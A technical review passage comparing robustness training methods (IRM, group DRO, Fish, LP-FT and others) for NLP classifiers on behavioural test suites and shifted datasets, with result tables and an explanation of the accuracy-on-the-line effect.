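For regularisation, Luz de Araujo and Roth set the L2 penalty to 0.1 and raised dropout from 0.1 to 0.3. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them. They also tested linear probing alone.

IRM, group DRO and Fish need training data divided into environments. Here each functionality is an environment, and ordinary examples, when included, form one more. The paraphrase task has up to 54 environments. If a method samples them equally often, ordinary question pairs make up about 2% of its training examples, compared with more than three quarters in a simple mixture. In the IID+T configuration, the model is then trained on very few examples of the task it is meant to learn.

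Some functionalities are also poor environments for IRM because all their cases have the same label, as in each of the MultiNLI groups. If a model gets all of those cases right, the IRM penalty is close to zero only when the model is almost certain or almost undecided, whichever features it uses. The penalty then has little to do with whether the model relies on a shortcut.

Group DRO has a different problem, because the losses it compares are on different scales. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on a minimum functionality test. On an invariance test, a model that gives the same label a probability of 0.9 for both versions of the input has a loss of 0.33, even though it passes the test. Unless someone rescales the losses, group DRO will put more weight on the invariance test.

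LP-FT is a poor match for two of the three configurations because it starts only in their second step, after standard fine-tuning has already trained the final layer and changed the features. In IID+T, LP-FT begins with a pretrained network and a new final layer, as its designers intended.

The test used the same computing budget for every method, with no tuning of settings specific to one method, such as the IRM penalty weight. These values came from the original papers and from Dranker and colleagues' NLI experiments, so some methods might do better with tuning. This is most likely for IRM, since earlier experiments used penalty weights anywhere from 1 to 10,000. Group DRO is less affected by the lack of tuning, because every run lasted between one and three epochs, which provides the early stopping it needed on MultiNLI.

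### How they chose the remaining settings

For each method they searched over two batch sizes, three learning rates and three training lengths, 18 combinations in all, and kept the one that did best on the validation part of the suite. That part contains cases from every functionality. The description of the hold-out procedure mentions removing functionalities from the training part but not from the validation part, so they appear to have chosen settings using cases from functionalities that were supposed to be unseen. The HateCheck study explicitly included half of the held-out cases in its validation set and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss.

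A developer could not tune hyperparameters on a behaviour that nobody had thought to test, so the scores on unseen functionalities are probably somewhat too high. The effect may be small when only one functionality is held out, because it is one of many in the validation data and can only influence a choice among 18 hyperparameter combinations. It could be larger for a whole test type, since MFTs make up about 80% of the sentiment suite. Excluding the held-out cases from tuning would have required a separate search for each functionality. For the paraphrase suite, which has around 50, this would take about 900 training runs for a single method in a single configuration.

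The leak favours every model trained on suite data over the IID baseline, which had no hyperparameter search on the validation cases. It matters less when comparing a special method with the matched baseline, because both went through the same search on the same cases. A method whose results vary more with the learning rate or the number of epochs could still gain more from the leak.

The search also left out the ordinary data, so it could have selected a setting that improved the suite results but damaged performance on film reviews or Quora questions. This makes losses on ordinary data more likely, especially in IID→T. Choosing the settings by a G score on validation data, with the held-out functionalities removed, would have addressed both problems.

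## Results of the head-to-head test

Training on the behavioural test cases raised BERT's average G score by about seven points, and plain fine-tuning on the same cases achieved nearly all of that gain. In the best configuration, Fish, LP-FT, group DRO and IRM scored between 2.4 points below plain fine-tuning and 0.1 points above it. Larger differences appeared only in configurations where some of the methods failed outright.

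The table summarises Luz de Araujo and Roth's published results for all eight ways of training on the suite data. IID→T finishes training on suite cases alone, IID+T trains on a single mixture, and IID→(IID+T) finishes training on the mixture. Each G score is the average of 12 values, because each of the three tasks is scored on seen functionalities, unseen functionalities, unseen classes and unseen test types. The "ordinary" columns are calculated from the published scores and show the mean of accuracy on film reviews (SST-2), accuracy on Quora question pairs and the share of exact answers on SQuAD.

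| Method | IID→T: average G | IID→T: ordinary | IID+T: average G | IID+T: ordinary | IID→(IID+T): average G | IID→(IID+T): ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID baseline (no suite data) | 71.74 | 89.2 | 71.74 | 89.2 | 71.74 | 89.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.21 | 58.5 | 78.52 | 89.5 | 78.77 | 88.7 |
| Stronger L2 penalty | 53.19 | 55.8 | 78.36 | 89.1 | 78.75 | 88.5 |
| More dropout | 54.67 | 57.2 | 78.81 | 88.9 | 79.17 | 88.6 |
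| Linear probing | 72.61 | 86.3 | 48.06 | 53.8 | 72.66 | 89.2 |
| LP-FT | 54.60 | 57.1 | 78.29 | 89.5 | 78.51 | 88.6 |
| IRM | 74.91 | 83.7 | 45.82 | 39.5 | 76.34 | 87.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.64 | 55.7 | 71.04 | 81.7 | 76.86 | 85.1 |
| Fish | 78.39 | 85.8 | 71.76 | 78.5 | 78.86 | 87.7 |

### Extra data or better methods

All eight methods beat the IID baseline in the IID→(IID+T) configuration, which Luz de Araujo and Roth call the most consistently good one. Plain fine-tuning in that configuration beat the baseline by 7.03 points, compared with 7.12 for Fish and 7.43 for dropout, the best method. The extra data therefore account for about 99% of Fish's gain and 95% of dropout's.

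Most of the seven points also come from the easiest of the four tests, in which the model is tested on new cases of functionalities it was trained on. The next table shows the G score for each test in the IID→(IID+T) configuration, averaged over the three tasks. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen classes | Unseen test types |
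|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID baseline | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.7 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Stronger L2 penalty | 92.9 | 78.8 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| More dropout | 93.0 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 70.1 |
| Linear probing | 75.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| LP-FT | 92.7 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 69.5 |
| IRM | 92.7 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 67.3 |
| Fish | 92.8 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 69.4 |

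Plain fine-tuning gained 20.9 points on seen functionalities, 7.4 on unseen ones and 1.5 on unseen classes, but lost 1.7 on unseen test types. The average gain was 7.0 points, of which seen functionalities contributed 5.2. A developer who trains on a test suite and reports the score on new cases from it would greatly overstate how well the model handles behaviours the suite's makers did not think of.

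On unseen functionalities, Fish's G score was 0.7 points higher than that of plain fine-tuning, and IRM's was 0.4 points higher. On unseen classes, IRM led by a little over one point. The G score understates these gains because it also counts the ordinary data, on which both methods lost about one point more than plain fine-tuning did. Solving the G score formula for the average pass rate on unseen functionalities gives 60.0% for the IID baseline, 72.2% for plain fine-tuning, 73.3% for IRM and 74.1% for Fish. On unseen classes, the pass rates were 60.0% for the baseline, 62.7% for plain fine-tuning, 63.1% for Fish and 65.2% for IRM. IRM and Fish may therefore help slightly with new behaviours but do slightly worse on familiar data.

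LP-FT and group DRO did not show even that. On unseen functionalities, both had pass rates of about 71%, below plain fine-tuning.

### Differences between tasks

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives G scores for unseen functionalities and then for unseen classes, again in the IID→(IID+T) configuration.

| Method | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Reading comprehension |
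|---|---|---|---|
| IID baseline | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.0 / 80.4 | 79.2 / 75.9 | 68.2 / 63.5 |
| More dropout | 89.6 / 85.8 | 79.2 / 74.1 | 68.6 / 63.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 / 76.2 | 78.3 / 76.9 | 67.7 / 67.6 |
| IRM | 88.9 / 81.8 | 79.9 / 75.6 | 69.9 / 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 89.4 / 81.5 | 77.0 / 73.8 | 64.0 / 61.4 |
| Fish | 91.4 / 76.2 | 78.9 / 76.4 | 69.2 / 67.7 |

Training on suite data helped most on the sentiment task. There, 22 of the 24 combinations of method and configuration, across three configurations, had significantly higher G scores than the IID baseline on unseen functionalities, and 20 did on unseen classes. On the paraphrase task, only seven combinations beat the baseline on unseen classes, and the largest gain was 2.19 points. In reading comprehension, a third of the combinations beat the baseline on unseen functionalities, and none did on unseen classes.

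Fish's average on unseen classes was almost the same as that of plain fine-tuning because it scored 4.2 points lower on sentiment and 4.2 points higher on reading comprehension. LP-FT had nearly the same pattern. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested each score for a significant difference from the IID baseline but not from plain fine-tuning on the same data, and they report no spread between random seeds. The stronger L2 penalty, which is a small, generic change to training, lowered the score on unseen classes by 2.5 points for sentiment and raised it by 3.3 for reading comprehension. Differences of this size in a single cell are therefore weak evidence for a method.

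These figures favour Fish and LP-FT in one respect. With either method, or with linear probing or the L2 penalty, IID→(IID+T) never did significantly worse than the IID baseline on unseen functionalities or classes in any task. The same was not true of plain fine-tuning, whose average pass rate on unseen classes in reading comprehension fell from 56.3% to 51.3%, while Fish reached 57.4% and LP-FT 56.7%. Here Fish and LP-FT seem to have prevented the suite data from harming the model, but they did only about as well as the baseline trained without that data.

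In reading comprehension, most methods beat the baseline on possessive pronouns after training on the other two functionalities in the same class, which test personal pronouns and the words "former" and "latter". Improvements were much rarer when the whole class was missing from training. Luz de Araujo and Roth leave open why models did not generalise to personal pronouns in the same way. Their earlier hate speech study found the same limit, with gains on held-out functionalities but none on held-out classes.

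### Models that ignored the question

Most of the reading comprehension models lost nearly all their accuracy on SQuAD when the second step trained them only on suite cases (IID→T). The starting model gave exact-match answers to 84.58% of SQuAD questions. That fell to 3.82% after plain fine-tuning on the suite cases, 1.57% with more dropout, 1.15% with LP-FT, 0.83% with the stronger L2 penalty and 0.61% with group DRO.

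These models had nevertheless learnt the suite. Plain fine-tuning had a G score of 7.33 on seen functionalities, close to the 7.36 that a model with an ordinary score of 3.82 would get if it passed every suite case.

Luz de Araujo and Roth read the answers and found that some models gave the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. These models did this on the invariance tests and on ordinary SQuAD questions, but answered the labelled suite cases almost perfectly.

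The sources of the texts suggest how a model could pass the suite and still do badly on SQuAD. The labelled cases come from templates, with short passages such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." The invariance cases are altered SQuAD passages, and their loss rewards an answer that stays the same, whether or not it is right. The only Wikipedia text in the second training step therefore comes without correct answers. A model can satisfy the whole suite by answering the template questions correctly and giving a fixed answer to anything that looks like Wikipedia, which includes every passage in the SQuAD test set.

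Three methods avoided the collapse. Linear probing kept 84.05% on SQuAD, Fish 84.03% and IRM 83.05%. Linear probing cannot change the features, and it learnt little of the suite, with an implied pass rate of about 70% on seen functionalities. Fish and IRM passed about 98% of the seen cases and still answered SQuAD questions almost as well as before. This is the best result for Fish and IRM in the experiment, and it would matter to a developer who no longer has the original training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth do not explain it. Fish may have done well partly because each round moves the weights only part of the way towards the trial copy, which would keep the model closer to its starting point.

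Reading comprehension accounts for nearly all of Fish's advantage in the IID→T configuration. Fish's average G score was 78.39, compared with 56.21 for plain fine-tuning, but the averages for sentiment and paraphrases alone were 81.2 and 80.8. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that naive training on test cases generalises poorly and that more sophisticated algorithms can do better. The comparison supports this for reading comprehension when the model trains only on the suite, but adding ordinary data to the second step solved the problem without a special method. Plain fine-tuning reached 83.41% on SQuAD in IID→(IID+T) and 85.45% in IID+T.

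A sentiment model collapsed in a similar way when its second step used only invariance and directional tests, without training on the labelled suite cases. It called 95.18% of the film reviews negative, when the correct share was 47.25%, and 0.29% of the labelled suite cases negative, when the correct share was 43.42%. Constant predictions satisfy tests that check only whether a prediction changes, and this model gave nearly the same prediction for all texts of one kind, though a different one for each kind.

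The paraphrase model did not collapse when trained without minimum functionality tests. Its directional tests have correct labels, because changing the location in one of two questions makes them different questions. The model predicted "not duplicate" for 58.70% of the Quora pairs, close to the true share of 63.25%.

A G score for unseen test types can miss this kind of failure. The published scores are consistent with using one ordinary score per method and configuration, taken from the model trained on the whole suite. For instance, LP-FT's four reading scores in IID→T lie between 2.23 and 2.27, which would be unlikely if each held-out model had contributed its own SQuAD score. The collapsed sentiment model labelled so many film reviews negative that it can have classified at most about 52% of them correctly, but the G score for unseen types appears to use 82.34%.

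### Too little ordinary data

IRM, group DRO and Fish did badly in the single-mixture configuration (IID+T), where the model starts from pretrained BERT and has to learn the task and the suite together. The table shows scores on ordinary data.

| Method, IID+T | SST-2 | Quora pairs | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.28% | 91.87% | 85.45% |
| Group DRO | 86.24% | 84.28% | 74.51% |
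| Fish | 87.39% | 77.64% | 70.50% |
| IRM | 57.11% | 50.59% | 10.94% |

Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that these models saw too few ordinary examples because the ordinary data made up only one of as many as 54 environments. The paraphrase mixture has about 363,000 Quora pairs and 103,000 suite examples. If an epoch draws 466,000 examples, split equally among the environments, only about 8,600 of them are Quora pairs.

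The IID→(IID+T) results are consistent with this. In that setup, the model learns the task before the environments are introduced. On Quora pairs, Fish reached 90.74%, IRM 90.17% and group DRO 88.37%.

Unlike Fish, group DRO gives more weight to an environment with a high loss, so it can raise the weight of the ordinary data if the model is doing badly there. This partial protection could be why it did better than Fish on Quora pairs and SQuAD in the mixture, though not on the film reviews.

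A shortage of ordinary examples does not fully explain IRM's failure. On Quora pairs, IRM scored below the 63.25% a model would get by always answering "not duplicate", while Fish, with a similar shortage, scored 27 points higher. IRM still learnt the suite well, with an implied pass rate on seen functionalities close to 100% for sentiment and 96% for paraphrases. IRM's penalty may have added to the problem, since it made IRM collapse on small natural datasets in Dranker and colleagues' experiments. The published scores cannot separate the two causes.

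Nobody tested the obvious remedy of drawing batches of ordinary data more often than batches from any one functionality. This small change to Fish or IRM would make their training data more like the mixture that plain fine-tuning uses, and so make the comparison fairer.

### Frozen features and LP-FT

Linear probing failed in the same configuration for a different reason. It was trained on the full mixture, including all the ordinary examples, but scored only 78.44% on film reviews, 66.50% on Quora pairs and 16.58% on SQuAD. Luz de Araujo and Roth attribute these scores to BERT's frozen features not being good enough for the tasks without fine-tuning. Linear probing did much better in the two configurations that start with ordinary fine-tuning. In IID→(IID+T), it matched the IID baseline on Quora pairs and scored 0.5 points higher on film reviews, a difference of two reviews.

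IID+T is also the configuration that suits LP-FT best, because LP-FT starts from a new final layer there. LP-FT averaged 78.29, compared with 78.52 for plain fine-tuning. It averaged 79.0 on unseen functionalities, compared with 78.5 for plain fine-tuning, and 71.1 on unseen classes, compared with 72.4.

According to the feature distortion argument, LP-FT helps when a linear layer on the frozen features already solves the task fairly well. On Quora pairs the linear layer was only three points better than always answering "not duplicate", and on SQuAD it was right about one time in six, so LP-FT had little to preserve. LP-FT reached 91.16% on Quora pairs and 86.13% on SQuAD, within a point of plain fine-tuning on both, so the poor starting layer did no lasting harm.

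### IRM on unseen test types

IRM's average in the best configuration was 2.43 points below that of plain fine-tuning because of a single result. On unseen test types in reading comprehension, IRM's G score was 29.84, compared with 62.94 for plain fine-tuning. Excluding that result from both averages would put IRM slightly ahead, at 80.6 compared with 80.2.

The G score of 29.84 implies an average pass rate of about 18%. IRM had a similar score, 35.90, in the IID→T configuration, so it fails whether or not the second step includes ordinary data. Fish, which treats the same functionalities as environments, scored 62.10 and 65.90 in the two configurations.

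Luz de Araujo and Roth do not discuss this result, but the design of the test may explain it. The reading suite has only labelled cases and invariance tests. When the labelled cases are the unseen type, the suite contributes only invariance cases to the training split, about half of roughly 2,000. A model that gives one fixed answer with complete confidence has zero loss and zero IRM penalty on all of them. A heavy, untuned penalty could have pushed the model towards such an answer, even though the training data also included SQuAD questions.

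On unseen test types, no method beat the IID baseline in reading comprehension, and only one combination did in sentiment analysis. The paper's text gives this as dropout in IID→T, but in its table that combination scored 68.13, below the baseline's 72.94. The intended combination is probably dropout in IID+T, which scored 74.03.

### Lookalike cases with opposite labels

Holding out a single functionality can make a model worse than if it had been trained without any suite data. Luz de Araujo and Roth call this negative transfer. Their example is a pair of paraphrase functionalities with nearly identical templates but opposite labels, one for relations where order matters and one for relations where it does not.

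One of the 54 environments is the ordinary data, so the suite has 53 functionalities. Suppose two of them need different labels, but a model treats their templates the same way. A model trained on neither passes one and fails the other. In the hold-out test, the model trains on each in turn and fails the other, so it fails both. This one pair lowers the average pass rate by 1/53, or about 1.9 points. Averaged over all functionalities, models still did better on unseen functionalities than on unseen classes, because training on related cases usually helps.

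The conflict exists only because Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected the suite. The original version labelled the order-sensitive pairs as duplicates too, apparently by mistake. With those labels, a model that always answered "duplicate" for such templates would have passed both functionalities, and its hold-out score would have been higher for following the wrong rule.

IRM, group DRO and Fish have no obvious way to prevent this kind of error. All three rely on differences between training environments, but the order-sensitive cases that would expose the shortcut are held out, so the template appears with the same label in every training environment that contains it.

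### The cost on ordinary data

Training on suite cases lowered performance on ordinary data in most combinations, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the configuration. The table shows the change from the IID baseline in points.

| Configuration | Training method | SST-2 | Quora pairs | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID→T | Average of all eight | −9.4 | −3.5 | −52.2 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | −9.4 | −1.9 | −80.8 |
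| IID+T | Average of all eight | −7.6 | −10.8 | −20.2 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| IID→(IID+T) | Average of all eight | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | −0.9 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Averaged over all methods, IID→(IID+T) is the most robust configuration on ordinary data, as Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude, but the average for IID+T includes the failures of IRM, Fish, group DRO and linear probing. The other four approaches (plain fine-tuning, L2, dropout and LP-FT) had a mean ordinary score of 89.3 in IID+T and 88.6 in IID→(IID+T), compared with 89.2 for the IID baseline. A developer who uses plain fine-tuning can therefore add the suite cases to the original training data in one step and lose almost nothing on ordinary data.

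In the best configuration, group DRO lost the most, dropping 3.2 points on film reviews, 2.9 on Quora pairs and 6.2 on SQuAD. On the same three datasets, Fish lost 1.8, 0.5 and 2.1 points, and IRM lost 1.4, 1.1 and 2.4. Linear probing lost nothing on average but gained the least from the suite, with an average G score 0.9 points above the IID baseline.

The losses from suite-only training are an example of what *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) calls specification overfitting. This happens when training a system to do well on a measure of some desirable property makes it worse at its main task or on other properties. The paper surveys 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured such a property. Of these, 62 also tried to improve it, 48 checked how the attempt affected other measures, and 59 gave no advice on how developers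 should use the results.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers may have to show that their systems meet technical standards, but the Act gives no guidance on how to improve a system that falls short. Roth and colleagues read it as assuming that changes made to meet a standard will not harm overall performance. This assumption failed badly in the small SQuAD experiment, where a reading model passed almost every test case but answered fewer than 4% of ordinary questions.

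### BERT models, few reviews and untuned methods

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested only BERT models, which are older and much smaller than the models developers now fine-tune. Weak frozen features hurt linear probing and gave LP-FT little to preserve, but this weakness may be specific to models of this type. The fixed answers have a more general cause, since a loss that rewards only stable answers would also reward fixed answers in a larger model.

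The sentiment results are the least certain on ordinary data because the test set has 436 reviews, each worth 0.23 points. Plain fine-tuning's loss of 0.9 points in the best configuration is a difference of four reviews. The Quora and SQuAD test sets are large enough to detect differences of a point or two. The suite data for sentiment also includes tweets about airlines, so part of the loss on film reviews may come from the change of subject rather than the behaviours the suite tests.

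The lack of method-specific tuning matters most for IRM. The untuned penalty weight could explain both its failure in the single mixture and its low score on unseen test types, but the experiment does not show how much tuning would have changed either result. Tuning the strength of gradient matching in Fish would probably not have produced a clear lead over plain fine-tuning, because Shi and colleagues had found that varying it made little difference.

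## Larger language models on many shifted test sets

The main experiments on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, do not include IRM, group DRO, Fish or LP-FT. They provide indirect evidence about the value of special training by showing the effects of model size, prompting and the choice of test set.

### Five other methods on 20 datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, question answering and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Each task has one dataset for training and three shifted ones for testing. They compared standard fine-tuning with five general methods for making models more robust. They used small models, DeBERTa-base for entity recognition and T5-base (about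 220 million parameters) for the other tasks.

The table shows each method's average change in points from standard fine-tuning, calculated from the published scores. Word edits and the ensemble apply to only three of the five tasks.

| Method | What it does | Familiar data | Shifted data | Shifted datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Trains on small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors | 0.0 | +0.9 | 9 of 15 |
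| Label smoothing | Sets training targets slightly below certainty | −0.2 | −0.2 | 7 of 15 |
| Focal loss | Gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy | −0.2 | −0.4 | 8 of 15 |
| Word edits (EDA) | Adds copies of examples with random word changes | −7.7 | −1.3 | 2 of 9 |
| Ensemble | Trains alongside a second model that is meant to absorb known shortcuts | −18.7 | −10.5 | 1 of 9 |

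Only FreeLB had a positive average gain on shifted data, and most of that gain comes from a few datasets. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on AdvCivil, a set of adversarially altered comments. However, the paper gives two AdvCivil scores for standard fine-tuning, 57.5% and 50.7%, which differ by more than FreeLB's gain. On the other 14 datasets, FreeLB gained 0.5 points on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method does well on every dataset within a task.

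Fine-tuning a larger model, T5-3B (three billion parameters), helped more. On the four tasks where the small model was T5-base, T5-3B scored about the same as T5-base on familiar data and between 2.8 and 3.7 points higher on shifted data, depending on which published baseline one uses for toxicity. FreeLB's average gain on the same 12 datasets was 0.9 points.

Yuan and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models using in-context learning, in which a developer puts a few labelled examples into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The next table shows results for the two fine-tuned models and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which received examples from the familiar dataset. Each cell gives the score on familiar data, then the average score on the three shifted datasets.

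| Task | Small model, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 / 57.5 | 90.6 / 58.7 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 / 59.6 | 86.3 / 64.8 | 78.2 / 68.3 |
| NLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 90.6 / 51.9 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 / 54.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 / 50.8 | 94.4 / 52.9 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

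The prompted model scored lower than the fine-tuned models on familiar data in all five tasks, but higher on shifted data in four of them. Yuan and colleagues point out that large models were trained on much of the public internet, possibly including the test sets, so the shifted data may not be new to them and their scores may partly reflect memorisation. The prompted model is also much larger than the fine-tuned ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of size.

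### Fine-tuning and prompting at the same size

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in models of the same size. It used seven models from the openly available OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both approaches used the same 16 examples, drawn from MultiNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset. Fine-tuning reused the word-prediction layer as the classifier.

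The test set was the part of HANS where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, which makes word overlap misleading. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than in-context learning at each size, averaged over ten samples of examples. Mosbach and colleagues chose each fine-tuned model's checkpoint (a version saved during training) by its accuracy on familiar data.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
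|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning did well with the smallest models. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning worked on HANS but in-context learning mostly did not. In-context learning caught up at 30 billion. With Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion.

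Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion parameters on both familiar and shifted data, but the table doesn't support this for shifted data. Their main charts show fine-tuning doing better, but for those they chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on HANS, which a developer without shifted examples could not do.

A developer would need few shifted examples to choose a checkpoint, though. In runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 random shifted examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full shifted set. The sampling error with 50 examples is up to seven percentage points, small enough to tell a good checkpoint from one near chance.

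The effect of more training data also depended on model size. In the smallest models, extra examples raised accuracy on in-distribution data but left HANS accuracy low. In the larger models, they raised both, so standard fine-tuning of a larger model succeeded on a test set where IRM had failed with BERT.

The result does not hold for every task. On paraphrase identification with 16 examples, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better on familiar data than a model that always gives the most common answer.

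### Seven test sets at once

Success on HANS might be weak evidence of how well a model handles other shifted data. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that some popular pairings of training and test data are no longer very useful for studying robustness. Contrast sets, which group slightly different examples with different labels, still exposed major weaknesses in the same period.

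Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested directly whether doing well on one shifted set goes with doing well on another. They fine-tuned OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models of 7 to 32 billion on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They trained the models with LoRA and reused the word-prediction layer. They removed the "neutral" examples, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. Each model then faced the other of the two datasets, RTE, HANS and four further ones:

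- SciTail uses science exam questions.
- ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models.
- WNLI asks what a pronoun refers to.
- PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of the word order.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | OPT-30B, 32 examples | OPT-30B, 128 examples | OLMo2-32B, 32 examples | OLMo2-32B, 128 examples |
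|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 75.8% | 96.1% | 67.7% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 62.5% | 86.0% | 59.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 60.9% | 76.8% | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 54.5% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 53.4% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 50.8% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 51.4% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 50.9% | 49.7% | 57.0% | 69.6% |

With 128 examples, OPT-30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. Taken alone, these scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model had learnt to compare sentences. The PAWS score near 50% could mean that the model guesses, or that it calls nearly every pair entailed because the two sentences share their words.

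Going from 32 to 128 examples raised OPT-30B's accuracy by 20 points on SNLI and 24 on MultiNLI, but its accuracy on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI stayed close to chance. OLMo2-32B improved on those three and gained nothing on SciTail. The two models differ by only 1.9 points on SNLI, but OPT-30B is 16 points more accurate on SciTail and OLMo2-32B is 22 points more accurate on WNLI.

These comparisons mix several influences, because a better model tends to do better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing the effect of a third. During each fine-tuning run they recorded the model's accuracy at many checkpoints $t$, both on familiar data ($s_t^{\text{ind}}$) and on each shifted set $d$ ($s_t^{d}$). For each shifted set they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy,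 and took the difference between the actual and predicted values:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{ind}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1, d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big)$$

Suppose a checkpoint scores 90% on SNLI, and models at that level usually score 65% on RTE and 60% on HANS. If this one scores 70% on RTE and 64% on HANS, its differences are +5 and +4 percentage points. If checkpoints that do better than expected on RTE also tend to do better than expected on HANS, $\rho$ is positive.

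Accuracies on two shifted sets can have a high ordinary correlation without any such link. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with familiar accuracy, and the two have no other connection, their correlation with each other is still 0.64. If $f^d$ is a straight line, their partial correlation is then zero.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models and did not depend much on whether the training data came from SNLI or MultiNLI.

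The experiment compares checkpoints of standard fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure whether a gain from IRM or group DRO on one test set would carry over to another. The training sets were tiny, and results varied widely between runs. OLMo2-32B trained on MultiNLI averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, which would fit two runs at about 96% and one at about 53%. Tests for whether the models had seen the datasets in pretraining were mostly inconclusive. Even so, a method's gain on a single shifted test set gives little reason to expect a gain on another.

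### Why familiar and shifted accuracy often rise together

Boglioni and colleagues had to remove the effect of accuracy on familiar data because it usually predicts accuracy on shifted data well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured this relationship in more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted ones, and on many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation on CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made the same way as CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years.

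The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. On a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, models with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy on familiar data would score 72%, 82% and 88% on shifted data. All three lose accuracy under the shift, but their ranking stays the same.

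Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model. Each label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Calculating the accuracy before and after the shift gives

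$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$.

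The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifier learnt. Test sets such as HANS break this condition, because their makers chose examples on which models that rely on word overlap would fail. In the formula, $\Delta$ then points against $\theta$, and the second term can be large.

When models fall on the line, anything that improves familiar accuracy also improves shifted accuracy, and vice versa. Changing the size of the model, the regularisation, the length of training or the amount of data moved Miller and colleagues' models along the line but not off it. In that case, a special training method is worth using only if its models lie above the line. On Amazon reviews, IRM and group DRO lost accuracy on both familiar and unseen reviewers, as one would expect if they had only moved models down the line. On MultiNLI, where the shift targets a shortcut,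 group DRO traded a small loss in average accuracy for a large gain in the worst group.

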